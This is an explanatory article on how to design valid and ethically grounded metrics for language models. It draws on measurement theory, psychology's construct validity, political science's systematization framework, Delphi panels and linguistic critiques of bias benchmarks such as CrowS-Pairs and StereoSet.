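# Designing ethically grounded metrics for language models with data science, psychology and linguistics

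## How an abstract quality becomes a score

Language models are the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and a metric is a number that represents some quality of a model. The length of an answer or the seconds it took are easy to count, but people can't directly observe more contested qualities, such as how harmful, biased or empathic a model is, or how well it reasons. To score one of these, a metric's makers have to decide what the word means, which prompts to send, who judges the replies and how to combine the judgements. Some of these decisions are moral, such as whose sense of "harmful" counts. Data scientists, psychologists and linguists all have methods for making such decisions, which they developed mostly separately. A metric is ethically grounded if its makers can state and defend the decisions they made.

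### A chatbot that demeans people

Suppose a company asks a team to report how often its customer-service chatbot demeans people. (The case is hypothetical, figures included.) Demeaning behavior is a *construct*, an abstract quality that the team can measure only through its observable signs, here the words in the replies. Before anyone narrows the term, it covers slurs, mockery of someone's accent, condescension, perhaps a refund policy explained as if to a small child. This whole range of meanings is the *background concept*. The team has to choose from it. It might decide that a reply counts if it treats a person as less worthy or less competent because of a group they belong to, and that a curt tone alone does not count. An explicit definition of this sort, which states the signs that count and how they combine, is the *systematized concept*. (Both terms belong to a four-level framework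 for getting from a word to a number.)

Next the team writes 500 customer messages, each called an *item*. Three people read the chatbot's reply to each one and mark it as demeaning or not. The fixed set of messages and the scoring rule become a *benchmark* when the team uses them to compare chatbots. The *measurement instrument* is everything that produces the score: the messages, the written guidelines, the raters and the scoring rule. A team short of money may replace the raters with a *model judge*, a language model that scores another model's outputs, and the judge then becomes part of the instrument.

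The same 500 replies can get different scores depending on how many raters must flag a reply for it to count as demeaning. Suppose all three raters flag 20 replies, exactly two flag another 15, and only one flags another 45. The chatbot then demeans people in 16 percent of its replies if one flag is enough, 7 percent if a majority is required, and 4 percent if the raters must be unanimous.

*Reliability* is how consistent a score stays when something that should not matter changes, such as the day of the test or the choice between two equally trained raters. One form of it is *inter-rater agreement*, how often independent raters give the same label. Researchers usually correct this for chance, because raters can often agree by chance when most replies get the same label. In the example, all three raters agree on 440 of the 500 replies, or 88 percent, but 420 of those are harmless replies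 that nobody flagged. They agree on only 20 of the 80 replies that at least one rater flagged.

*Validity* is how far the evidence supports the meaning people give to a score. A filter that counts slurs would return the same figure every time, so it would be perfectly reliable, and it would miss every condescending reply. Validity comes in several kinds:

- *Construct validity* is how far a score supports claims about the construct it is named after, so that 7 percent really reflects demeaning replies and not, say, bluntness.
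- *Convergent validity* is evidence that the score tracks other measures of the same or a related construct, such as complaints from customers who felt belittled.
- *Discriminant validity* is evidence that the score does not merely track something different, such as the length of the replies.
- *Ecological validity* is agreement between the test score and behavior in realistic use, which here means with the messages real customers send.
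- *Consequential validity* is the view that the social effects of using a test bear on its validity, so that it would matter if the company used the score to justify worse service for speakers of some dialect.

Once many chatbots have been scored on many items, analysts can look for a *latent factor*, an unobserved variable inferred from correlations among the scores. If the chatbots that mock accents also talk down to older customers, one factor may account for both. Analysts can also use *item response theory*, a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the items together.

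### Three traditions

Machine learning's evaluation habits came from a funding problem. DARPA, the US defense department's research agency, had paid for much of early AI, and the research had delivered little of what was promised. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes a 1966 project that gave a group of students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system. In language technology, groups showed off small demonstrations. A senior researcher interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered the performance metric of the time as "Oh my God it does that? No machine ever did that before."

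Funding returned in the mid-1980s when Charles Wayne at DARPA put evaluation at the center of the program, according to Church and Hestness (2019) in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*. By the late 1980s the agency had settled on the common task framework, in which an organizer publishes examples with their correct answers, competitors build systems on them, and a referee scores every system on examples the competitors have not seen. Modern benchmarks add a public leaderboard. By Church and Hestness's account, evaluation sections were unusual in the field's papers in the early 1990s but had become standard ten years later.

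In its usual form a benchmark score is an average. Let the test set $D$ hold pairs of an input $x_i$ and a correct answer $y_i$, and let $\ell$ be a rule that gives the error of model $f$ on one item. The measured error is then

$$\hat{R}(f)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in D}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big).$$

If $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this is the share of wrong answers. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which a researcher may read it as an estimate of the error on new items: the test items played no part in building the model, they are independent draws from one population, and there are enough of them. Weaker conditions are sometimes sufficient. The estimate supports a claim only about more items of the same kind. The chatbot team cannot fully support even that claim, because it invented its 500 messages rather than sampling them randomly from a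 population.

Psychologists had a large and growing supply of tests but no agreed way to tell whether they measured anything. *Much Ado about Test Standards in Postwar US Psychology* (Kindel, 2022) traces the modern notion of construct validity to the report of an American Psychological Association committee on test standards, which the psychometrician Lee Cronbach chaired from 1950 to 1954. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) then developed the notion. Some tests have an outside criterion. For example, an employer who uses a test with blocks only needs to know whether it predicts good work. For other tests, the tester can define the whole body of content and sample items from it. Construct validation is for cases where neither a criterion nor a body of content adequately defines the quality, as with anxiety or demeaning replies.

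*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* gives the example of an imaginary test X, whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam (0 would mean no correlation, 1 a perfect one). X might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might instead measure academic ambition. The investigator then finds that X correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, .68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aim, which makes the ambition interpretation hard to defend. The evidence that X measures anxiety is the whole pattern of correlations, and it is only as good as the theory of anxiety that predicts the pattern. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* later included the social consequences of using a score in construct validity, a move that is still disputed.

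Linguists contribute theories of what sentences mean to different people. "Your English is very good" compliments a language student but can demean a colleague who grew up speaking English. Pragmatics is the branch of linguistics that studies how meaning depends on context. Linguists also use test suites, which are sets of sentences that differ in one feature at a time. The chatbot team could send the same complaint fifty times, changing only the customer's name. If the replies are ruder for some names, the name is the likely cause. Real customer messages are more lifelike, but they differ in many ways, which makes a cause harder to isolate. In *Targeting the Benchmark*, the computational linguist Schlangen (2020) observed that researchers typically leave implicit why a better leaderboard score is progress, "and progress towards what."

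Evaluation research is still divided. Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025), in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, annotated more than 125 evaluation papers by their goals, methods and research culture, and found that they fell into six groups.

| Group | Main aim | Typical disciplines | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Compare systems on a standard test | None stands out | 57% |
| Exploratory | Test a hypothesis about how a system behaves | AI, psychology, cognitive science | 14% |
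| Construct-oriented | Measure underlying abilities or traits | Psychology, cognitive science | 12% |
| "Evals" | Find unsafe behavior, often through adversarial probing | Security, biology | 10% |
| Test, evaluation, verification and validation | Guarantee limits on behavior | Control theory | 7.9% |
| Real-world impact | Measure effects on people who use the system | Social sciences | 3.2% |

Some papers count in two groups, and the shares are a rough guide because Burden and colleagues chose the papers themselves, favoring recent work. The chatbot team's question falls across at least three rows. Treating demeaning behavior as a trait is construct-oriented work, searching for the worst possible reply belongs to "evals", and finding out how the replies affect customers is a study of real-world impact. Linguistics is not a typical discipline of any group. The same term can also have different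 meanings. Developers and regulators run a "capability evaluation" to learn whether a system is safe to release, while a firm that wants to adopt the system uses the phrase for a check on whether it can automate a task.

### How the validity criticism reached machine learning

In 2019, Church and Hestness recommended psychology's concepts of reliability and validity to their colleagues because they worried that the literature was becoming one giant leaderboard. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) made a fuller case in *Measurement and Fairness*, a paper on fairness that appeared at a conference in March 2021. They argued that computer scientists tend to confuse a construct with its *operationalization*, the measurable stand-in they use for it, and that many harms arise from mismatches between the two.

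One example is a formula that rates schoolteachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. It gave an experienced New York teacher 6 points out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching hardly changes that much in a year, so the measure is unreliable, whether or not it captures teaching quality. Another example is software that picks patients for extra medical care in the United States. Many such models used the cost of care as a stand-in for the need for care. But costs also depend on access to care, and Black and white patients with comparable needs had very different costs. In one model that researchers examined, only 18 percent of the selected patients were Black. Comparing predicted costs with patients' actual health revealed the problem, which checking only the accuracy of the cost predictions would have missed.

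Jacobs and Wallach also argue that the long dispute over mathematical definitions of fairness is mostly about what fairness is, rather than about formulas. They want people to conduct this dispute about values openly, where those affected can follow it.

Later in 2021, the criticism turned to benchmarks themselves. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021), named after a children's book about a museum that claims to hold everything, criticized ImageNet, a huge collection of labeled photographs, and GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a suite of English tasks. The common task framework developed around narrow practical jobs such as speech recognition, where one can ask whether the test resembles the job. "Language understanding" is not a specific job of this kind, so one would expect a theory of understanding to guide the choice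 of tasks. GLUE's creators instead gathered 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues and filtered them largely on practical grounds, such as licensing problems and whether models still had room to improve.

Raji and colleagues found that GLUE did not cover pragmatics or properly treat negation. It also mixed knowledge of English, which is fairly self-contained, with knowledge of the world, which is open-ended. A system might pass by handling the form of sentences well, without doing anything a linguist would recognize as understanding. Yet in January 2021, Microsoft called a model's better-than-human score on GLUE's successor a milestone toward general AI.

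Raji and colleagues would keep benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks and use test suites, audits and error analysis for broader questions. They also make the stronger claim that no dataset can measure a general ability. Freiesleben and Zezulka, by contrast, hold that a benchmark can support a wider claim, including one about progress on image classification as a whole, if researchers state the extra assumptions and gather evidence for each. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because a benchmark that met these conditions would need the theory and varied evidence that Raji and colleagues said were missing.

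Incentives help explain why the practice persisted anyway. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) cites Koch and Peterson's argument that when publishing in a prestigious venue depends on a record score, a researcher's safest course is to make a small improvement to a proven method.

### What benchmark makers do now

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides the best count of current practice. Its review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A search for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" narrowed these to 2,189. The language model GPT-4o mini screened the titles and abstracts, leaving 522 papers. From these, 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduce a benchmark or substantially change one.

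For each benchmark, the reviewers coded the phenomenon (the review's word for a construct) it is meant to measure, the task, the metric, and the claims its makers draw from the results. For GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. The table gives the main results and how well two reviewers agreed when they coded the same paper.

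| Finding | Share | Agreement beyond chance (0 = none, 1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Defines the phenomenon | 78.2% of benchmarks | 0.07 |
| Definition is contested | 47.8% of those with a definition | 0.32 |
| Convenience sampling as part of the strategy | 27.0% of benchmarks | 0.12 |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% of benchmarks | Not reported |
| Evidence of construct validity | 53.4% of benchmarks | 0.31 |

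A definition is contested when people define the same word differently, as they do with "harmlessness". Using a contested definition is not a flaw in itself, provided the metric's makers say which meaning they chose.

Convenience sampling means taking items from whatever dataset is at hand. Bean and colleagues give the example of an exam that students sit without calculators. Its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. A further 12.3 percent of benchmarks used only convenience sampling, which would bring the total to about 39 percent, although elsewhere the review gives 27.0 percent as if it were the total.

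The 16.0 percent matters because small differences between models are often noise. Even if the chatbot team's 500 messages were a random sample, the chatbot's score of 7 percent would have a margin of error of roughly two points either way, and a rival chatbot that scored 9 percent might be no worse.

The 53.4 percent figure makes the field look somewhat better than it is, because the reviewers accepted modest evidence, including authors' suggestions that their design better captured what users want. The evidence for ecological validity is weaker than the headline figure implies. According to that figure, 31.2 percent of benchmarks include a comparison with a more realistic setting, but the detailed counts show that the reviewers considered 119 of these realistic already and that only 23 made the comparison.

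How far to trust these figures is itself a question of reliability. One main reviewer coded each paper, and a second independently coded a random sample of 46. Across 30 questions the two gave the same answer 68.1 percent of the time on average. The review corrects for chance with a statistic called the Brennan–Prediger kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-1/k}{1-1/k},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $k$ the number of possible answers. The average was 0.524, which the review calls moderate. The easy questions pull that average up. On whether a paper defines its phenomenon, a yes-or-no matter, reviewers agreed 53.7 percent of the time, and two people tossing coins would manage 50. Hence the 0.07 in the table. So the 78.2 percent could move a good deal with different reviewers, and the same goes for the sampling figure. The broad finding that weaknesses are common is safer than any single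 percentage.

The selection of papers has limits too. The automatic screening looked sound in a check on 50 papers, where it kept eight of the nine relevant ones, but nine is a small number. The selection covers only six conferences, so it leaves out benchmarks published in specialist journals and those that companies release without peer review. It also stops at the end of 2024, before much of the work on agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. *Measurement Without Validity* (August 2026), a paper about evaluating agents, still describes attention to construct validity in AI evaluation as limited, though it cites earlier literature for this.

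## Agreeing on what to measure

Almost half of the definitions in Bean and colleagues' review were contested, so a team that wants to measure harm or empathy will probably have to debate the definition first. Political scientists have long had the same problem with "democracy" and "ideology". In 2001, two of them, Robert Adcock and David Collier, set out a procedure for turning such a concept into a number, because they thought their colleagues paid too little attention to whether the number matched the concept. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapted the procedure for AI systems that generate text or images.

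Their framework has four levels: the background concept, the systematized concept, the measurement instruments, and the measurements themselves. Four processes link the levels. *Systematization* narrows the background concept to an explicit definition, and *operationalization* turns the definition into instruments. *Application* is the use of those instruments on data to get measurements. *Interrogation* is the search for faults at any stage, and it can lead a team to return to an earlier level.

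### From a loose idea to a count

The paper's main example, which is close to the chatbot team's problem, is measuring how much text that demeans social groups a system produces. The background concept initially covers every social group and every idea of what demeaning means. Wallach and colleagues first narrow the groups to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then define text as demeaning if it has dehumanizing or offensive associations or otherwise threatens people's security or dignity.

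Many teams would stop there and hand the definition to raters. But two raters could both accept it and still disagree about most sentences, because it doesn't say what a threat to dignity looks like on the page. The next step is therefore to search social psychology, sociolinguistics and anthropology for observable signs. Researchers in these fields often define demeaning text by its linguistic patterns, and the example uses five, from a linguistic taxonomy of harms:

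- equating a group with an animal
- calling for animal-like treatment of a group
- equating a group with an inanimate object
- ascribing the qualities of an object to a group
- equating a group with a disease or disorder

Each pattern gets an *indicator*, a variable that counts how often the pattern occurs in one output. If $c_p(o)$ is the count of pattern $p$ in output $o$, the amount of demeaning text in that output, and in a whole set $S$ of outputs, is

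$$D(o)=\sum_{p=1}^{5}c_p(o),\qquad D(S)=\sum_{o\in S}D(o).$$

A reply that described customers over 40 as "dinosaurs" who are "past their warranty" would score 2, with one point for comparing them to an animal and one for comparing them to an object.

The definition is incomplete without this rule for combining the counts, and the rule also involves moral judgment. Plain addition scores "dinosaur" the same as "disease" and ten mild remarks as worse than one vile one. A team that disagrees with those results can weight the patterns, but it then has to justify the weights.

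Operationalization starts when the team decides who will count the patterns. Sociolinguists are good at spotting patterns, and members of the three groups know things from experience that outsiders miss. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, are usually the cheapest but may need more training. All of them need guidelines with examples and counterexamples of each pattern, and a pilot run to expose ambiguities. If the counting is too expensive, the team may have to simplify the definition.

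Interrogation can reveal faults in a metric's definition or its implementation. A colleague may notice that the five patterns leave out common slurs, or people with disabilities may object that nobody listed calling them "inspirational". Both gaps are in the definition, so better raters would not fix them. An audit might instead find a bug that drops one of the five counts from the total, in which case the definition can stay as it is. One way to tell the two kinds of fault apart is to train a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) to find the same patterns. If its counts differ sharply from the raters' counts, the implementation is probably at fault, since both start from the same definition.

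### Who can join the argument

Wallach and colleagues call arguments about the definition *conceptual debates* and arguments about the implementation *operational debates*. If the team lists what counts as demeaning, a wheelchair user can argue that "inspirational" belongs on the list without knowing any programming. If the team instead goes straight from the word "demeaning" to collecting crowdworkers' labels and training a classifier on them, it still makes a choice about "inspirational", but that choice is spread across thousands of labels, where hardly anyone outside the team could find it.

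More technical-sounding concepts also need an agreed definition. Models sometimes reproduce pieces of their training data, which matters for privacy and copyright. Measuring this requires deciding whether a run of 30 tokens (words or fragments of words) is enough to count or whether it takes 50, and whether a translation counts. A copyright lawyer can dispute both decisions without reading the code.

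Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, tried this kind of participation with image generators. They held hour-long online workshops with 27 people: ten blind or low-vision people in the UK, nine current or former residents of Tamil Nadu and eight of Kerala. Participants viewed pictures of objects from their own culture, such as a guide cane or a Keralan racing boat, or heard them described, and explained which ones could represent the object to the public and why. The researchers turned these explanations into yes-or-no criteria. For example, a guide cane must be a long stick with white sections and a tip, and must not look like a wooden walking stick, which sighted people use.

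For comparison, the researchers had the language model GPT-4o write criteria for the same objects. Its criteria for a braille notetaker required a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person. Its criteria for a Kasavu saree, a white and gold garment from Kerala, overlapped a good deal with the community's. Asking the community seems to matter most for objects the model has little information about.

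Participants still disagreed about 33 percent of the workshop images, and the researchers dropped highly contested criteria, such as whether a guide cane may have red reflective tape. The remaining criteria cover the part of the concept that people already agreed on. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that this choice is value-laden. For a concept like demeaning text, where the contested cases are often the important ones, dropping contested criteria could remove much of what the team wanted to measure.

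### Amount, instances and population

A team with a good definition can still measure the wrong thing. In *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024) ask teams to state every task in one form: measure the *amount* of a *concept* in *instances* from a *population*. The chatbot team might fill in the blanks like this.

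| Element | What the team has to settle | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | A share of replies, an average count or a total | The share of replies with at least one pattern |
| Concept | Which signs count | The five patterns, plus slurs |
| Instances | The reply alone, or the reply with the message before it | The reply with the customer's message |
| Population | Which conversations the result is about | All customer chats in March |

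The choice of instance can change a label. If the instance leaves out the customer's message, a rater often can't tell whether praise for someone's English is a compliment or a slight.

The right population of chats depends on why the team is measuring. To learn what ordinary customers experience, it should sample ordinary chats. Using messages written to provoke the chatbot would make the team greatly overestimate the problem, although those messages would be the right choice for designing safeguards. A chatbot that has not launched is harder to test. Chats with an older chatbot are a poor substitute for chats with the new one, because what people type depends on the answers they have just received. Teams increasingly simulate users instead, and then have to show that the simulated users behave like real ones.

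Chouldechova and colleagues also separate the amount a team wants to know from the formula that estimates it. Suppose half of the chatbot team's 500 messages are complaints, and 30 of the 250 replies to complaints are demeaning, against 5 of the other 250. The raw score is the familiar 7 percent. But if complaints make up only a tenth of real chats, a better estimate for ordinary use is

$$0.1\times 12\%+0.9\times 2\%=3\%.$$

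The correction works only if the invented complaints resemble real ones, but the team would not have known it needed a correction if it had not named a population.

Chouldechova and colleagues admit that the template does not specify how to carry out the measurement, how to interpret the result, or what decision should follow.

### Reaching agreement and recording it

Somebody still has to decide whether "inspirational" goes on the list, and in an open meeting that may be the most senior or most talkative person. The Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963, is meant to prevent this. Each expert rates the proposed items alone. A coordinator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the ratings and the reasons behind them, and the experts rate the items again. This repeats until the ratings settle or the planned rounds run out.

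*On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026) describes a typical case, in which senior software engineers ranked pieces of code over three rounds by how easy they were to understand, a question with no answer key. *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark* (2025) used the method for a language model benchmark. Ten experts in general medicine and two in medical informatics settled over three rounds which of a family doctor's competencies the benchmark should cover.

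Delphi rounds do not always end in agreement. In *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), experts rated 48 statements about education. By the second round they agreed on 29, including all seven about how learning works but none of the four about its emotional side. A third round, with concrete examples, added only two more, and 87.8 percent of individual ratings did not change, so a fourth would probably have achieved little. A team in that position should report the disagreement, because pressing for consensus can produce shallow, forced agreement, which *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) lists among the method's known weaknesses, along with the difficulty of recruiting and keeping a panel.

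To decide which items to keep, a panel can use the content validity ratio, which C. H. Lawshe published in 1975. As *Calculating CVR*, a guide from Salisbury University, explains, Lawshe wanted to know how far a test overlaps with the abilities that a job requires. Each of $N$ panelists says whether an item is essential. If $n$ of them say yes,

$$\text{CVR}=\frac{n-N/2}{N/2}.$$

The ratio is 1 if everyone calls the item essential, 0 if exactly half do, and −1 if nobody does. On a panel of ten, nine votes give $(9-5)/5=0.8$ and six votes give $(6-5)/5=0.2$. Small panels can produce a positive ratio by luck. If all ten panelists voted by tossing a coin, six or more would vote yes about 38 percent of the time, and nine or more about 1 percent of the time. Scribbr's *What Is Content Validity?* therefore recommends checking the ratio against a critical value for the size of the panel.

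Now suppose that the panel consists of five linguists and five data scientists. A ratio of 0.2 can hide very different votes.

| Who cast the six votes | Linguists' ratio | Data scientists' ratio | Whole panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three linguists and three data scientists | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Five linguists and one data scientist | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.2 |

Suppose six members of a panel of five linguists and five data scientists vote for an item. If three votes come from each discipline, the item has moderate support in both. If all five linguists but only one data scientist vote for it, the panel has split by discipline. A split that lopsided would happen only about once in 21 times if the six votes fell at random. A team that looks only at the average might drop an item that everyone in one discipline considers essential, and nobody who later used the benchmark would know.

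When the linguists and data scientists on a panel vote differently on an item, they may be answering different questions. Suppose the item is praise for a customer's English. The linguists might vote yes because the praise implies surprise that the customer speaks English well, while the data scientists might vote no because they expect raters to label such praise inconsistently. The linguists would then be judging the definition and the data scientists the implementation. The panel can reveal this by voting separately on whether the item belongs to the concept and whether raters can label it. If the panel still splits on the first vote, the disagreement is about meaning, and the team should record each discipline's position and reasons.

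The ratio also covers only the items put to a vote. The website Statistics By Jim points out that it separates necessary questions from unnecessary ones but does not identify missing ones. If nobody proposes "inspirational", every item can score 1.0 and the definition will still be incomplete. That is a reason to collect proposals from the people affected before the first vote.

*AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format for the written record called a concept spec. It breaks a concept into patterns with slots. One pattern for hateful rhetoric is text that refers to a *target group* and conveys a *hate expression* toward it. The first slot can hold values such as religion or disability, and the second can hold slurs, negative stereotypes or dehumanization. The spec defines each value and gives the theory that justifies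 each pattern. A team could add the votes and the minority's reasons. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) found little guidance on how much detail is enough or whom to involve, and both questions remain open.

### What real teams do

Few teams work like this. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports on a team at a private American university that was building a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching. Szymanski joined the team for 12 weeks in the summer of 2025, observed its work for about 71 hours, and interviewed the three developers and the teaching consultants who served as experts.

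The developers wanted expert judgement from the start. They drafted evaluation criteria from online advice, found them too generic, and held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts, to improve the criteria. They planned to have a model judge apply the finished criteria. Several experts found it hard to remember that they were judging the criteria, not the chatbot. The experts also could not immediately see how changing a criterion affected the judge's scores, so they mostly made small edits to the wording.

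The team then asked the experts, who had helped write the definition, to rate the chatbot's replies. Reading whole conversations, choosing the criteria that applied and justifying each score was so tedious that the developers took over, reasoning that after the workshops they knew roughly how an expert would rate. This left the developers and the model judge to decide what the definition meant in each case. The developers adjusted the judge's instructions until its rankings came closer to the experts' and their own, though its scores could still shift when someone changed the wording of the prompt.

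As a rule of thumb, the developers replaced a criterion if most scores on it were perfect, because it was perhaps unimportant. This makes sense for finding differences between two models, but it is a risky way to define good teaching advice. A chatbot that never demeaned anyone would get perfect scores for respect, so the team might stop checking for it and not notice if a later update made the chatbot rude.

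This was one team at one institution, but interviews across many companies point to similar trouble. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, in fields from healthcare to law enforcement. Twelve began with "vibe checks", informal tests of whether the output felt right. Ten had trouble agreeing with colleagues on what the evaluation was for, and 17 had results they could not turn into improvements.

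One participant called a meeting to clarify what her colleagues meant by quality and found that the designers, product managers and engineers were all talking about different things. They settled on "groundedness", meaning whether the customer's documents support an answer, because it was the option they "were rejecting the least". When she later asked what they would do about a groundedness score of 0.5, and whether a bad score would make them withdraw the product, nobody answered.

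A panel could give groundedness a high content validity ratio and still, like the group, agree on the word without agreeing on what would follow from a score. Chouldechova and colleagues admit this gap in their template. Deciding in advance which score would delay a launch would help, and so would a more detailed definition. A young Black woman told another team in the study that its chatbot was patronizing. The team accepted this but didn't know whether to change the persona, the tone or the length of the replies. If it had counted specific patterns, it might at least have known which sentences to look at. Van der Maden and colleagues also recommend changing one component at a time, since a low score may come from the prompt, the model, the document search or some combination of them.

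### Is the extra work worth it?

Wallach and colleagues answer several objections they have heard. Some people say that current evaluations "kind of work" and everybody uses them. They reply that this is no longer enough when companies deploy the systems in more and more real settings, and that without a standard process it is hard to tell when two scores are comparable. Others lack the time or money to consult social scientists. Wallach and colleagues say the framework does not require such consultation, though it is probably wise when the stakes are high. They concede that getting the field to adopt the framework will take a lot of work, but say that any other way of improving evaluation would too.

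They also argue that people who already think about their assumptions should not find the framework burdensome. This is hard to reconcile with a later paper in which Agarwal and colleagues, including Wallach and several of the same co-authors, call systematization cognitively demanding and resource-intensive. In that study, an expert needed about 15 hours just to assess three versions of one concept. The objection about speed is fair for a small team with a launch date. One of van der Maden and colleagues' participants sensibly suggested that evaluation should be in proportion to the stakes.

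Van der Maden and colleagues are wary of new frameworks. One of their interviewees complained that existing ones are academic and untested in products, and the researchers would rather help teams make their informal practices more systematic. The two approaches may not differ much in practice. One interviewee examined his gut reactions to a model's stories, listed what he liked and disliked, and used the list as evaluation criteria, which is an informal kind of systematization.

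Agarwal and colleagues tested whether AI could help produce concept specs with less effort. They had OpenAI's o3, a model now well behind the best, write two specs each for hateful rhetoric and digital empathy. It wrote one from a single prompt and the other through a longer process with a literature review and a simulated panel of experts. For comparison, the researchers wrote their own specs based on published papers. One expert per concept, each a co-author, scored all three versions from 1 to 5. For hateful rhetoric, all three scored 1 for clarity. The AI versions scored 3 on fine distinctions, against 1 for the researchers' version, but they were inconsistent. One defined "gender" and "gender identity" so that both covered non-binary people.

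The study also tested how much the specs had in common by labeling the same texts under two specs and trying to predict one set of labels from the other. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing from how common each label is. Scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.51 for hateful rhetoric and from 0.12 to 0.32 for empathy. Two teams could therefore write careful definitions of empathy and still measure rather different things, though explicit definitions would at least let them see where they differ.

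Whether the framework leads to better metrics is still largely untested. *Position* argues for it without an experiment, and Agarwal and colleagues did not study whether their specs improved raters' labels. In the most relevant results, from Johnson and colleagues, labels based on their criteria matched the majority of participants on more than 80 percent of the workshop images. Some match was to be expected, because the criteria were based partly on the same participants' judgements.

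Their results on new images are more encouraging. The criteria exposed specific failures for developers to fix. For example, four of the five image models omitted the black membrane from every picture of a South Indian drum. But a clear definition did not guarantee good measurement. When GPT-4o applied the criteria, it agreed with a human rater 98 percent of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 46 percent of the time on whether a drumhead was made of the right material.

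To test whether writing a systematized concept first leads to better metrics, researchers could give several teams the same concept and budget, and ask only half the teams to take that step. They could then compare how well the two groups' scores predict something the metrics don't measure, such as user complaints.

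## Defining harm in language

A team counting stereotyping or demeaning replies has to decide which sentences qualify, and benchmark makers have often relied on intuition. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Su Lin Blodgett and four colleagues audited four benchmarks for stereotyping, including the widely used StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. They concluded that the benchmarks often lacked a clear account of what they measured, which linguists have since tried to provide.

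### Sentences in pairs

Much like a linguist's test suite, CrowS-Pairs consists of pairs of sentences that should differ only in the group they name, such as "Old people are always losing their keys" and "Young people are always losing their keys". If a language model assigns a higher probability to the first sentence, the group should be the reason. The score is the percentage of the 1,508 pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence, so a model with no bias toward either kind of sentence would score about 50.

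StereoSet keeps the group and changes the description. The model chooses between a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and a meaningless continuation of a text about, say, grandmothers. If $L$ is the percentage of cases in which it prefers a meaningful continuation to the meaningless one, and $s$ the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite, the combined score is

$$\text{ICAT}=L\times\frac{\min(s,\,100-s)}{50}.$$

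A model with $L=90$ and $s=60$ scores 72. Full marks require $s=50$, but a biased model could also reach 50 by always choosing the stereotype for half of the items and always rejecting it for the other half, because its biases would cancel out.

Blodgett and colleagues looked mainly at the sentences. Some of the faults they found concerned the idea of a stereotype, and others concerned how the pairs were written. The table illustrates four kinds of fault with invented examples.

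| Fault | Example pair | Why the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| No stereotype | "Norwegian salmon is delicious" / "Chilean salmon is delicious" | Both sentences are about fish |
| Groups that are not comparable | "Catholics are strict" / "Dentists are strict" | The swap replaces a religion with a job |
| Several changes at once | "The old man lost his keys" / "The young woman lost her phone" | Age, gender or the lost object could explain a preference |
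| False opposite | "Grandmothers knit" / "Not every grandmother knits" | The second sentence rejects the generalization without stating an opposite one |

Any of these can change the probabilities for reasons that have little to do with prejudice, and collecting more pairs of the same quality would not help.

The CrowS-Pairs team later warned on the dataset's page that its problems might make it a poor indicator of bias. StereoSet stayed in circulation, but *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, found its topics so unevenly represented that a model could look fairer overall while remaining biased about religion or gender. Both benchmarks are now mainly of historical interest, partly because they need sentence probabilities that many commercial chatbots do not reveal. Later tests such as BBQ have the model answer questions instead.

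### What a sentence does

A common definition of stereotyping in psychology is a fixed, overgeneralized belief about a group. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) argue that this definition, like the short definition of demeaning text, leaves out how the concept appears in language, so instruments based on it can measure different things.

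Corvi and colleagues, a Microsoft group of linguists and computer scientists, start instead from speech act theory, which the philosopher J. L. Austin set out in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). Austin argued that people do things by speaking. For example, a dinner guest who asks "Can you pass the salt?" is making a request.

- The *locution* is the words in their order. Taken literally, they ask about the hearer's abilities.
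- The *illocution* is what the guest does in uttering them, namely ask for the salt. "This food needs salt!" could perform the same act with quite different words.
- The *perlocution* is what happens in the world as a result. The hearer may pass the salt, pass the pepper by mistake, or take offense at the comment on the cooking.

A metric can go wrong by confusing these levels. A filter that counts slurs measures only locution, so it misses condescension. A survey of how customers felt measures perlocution, which depends on the customer as well as the sentence.

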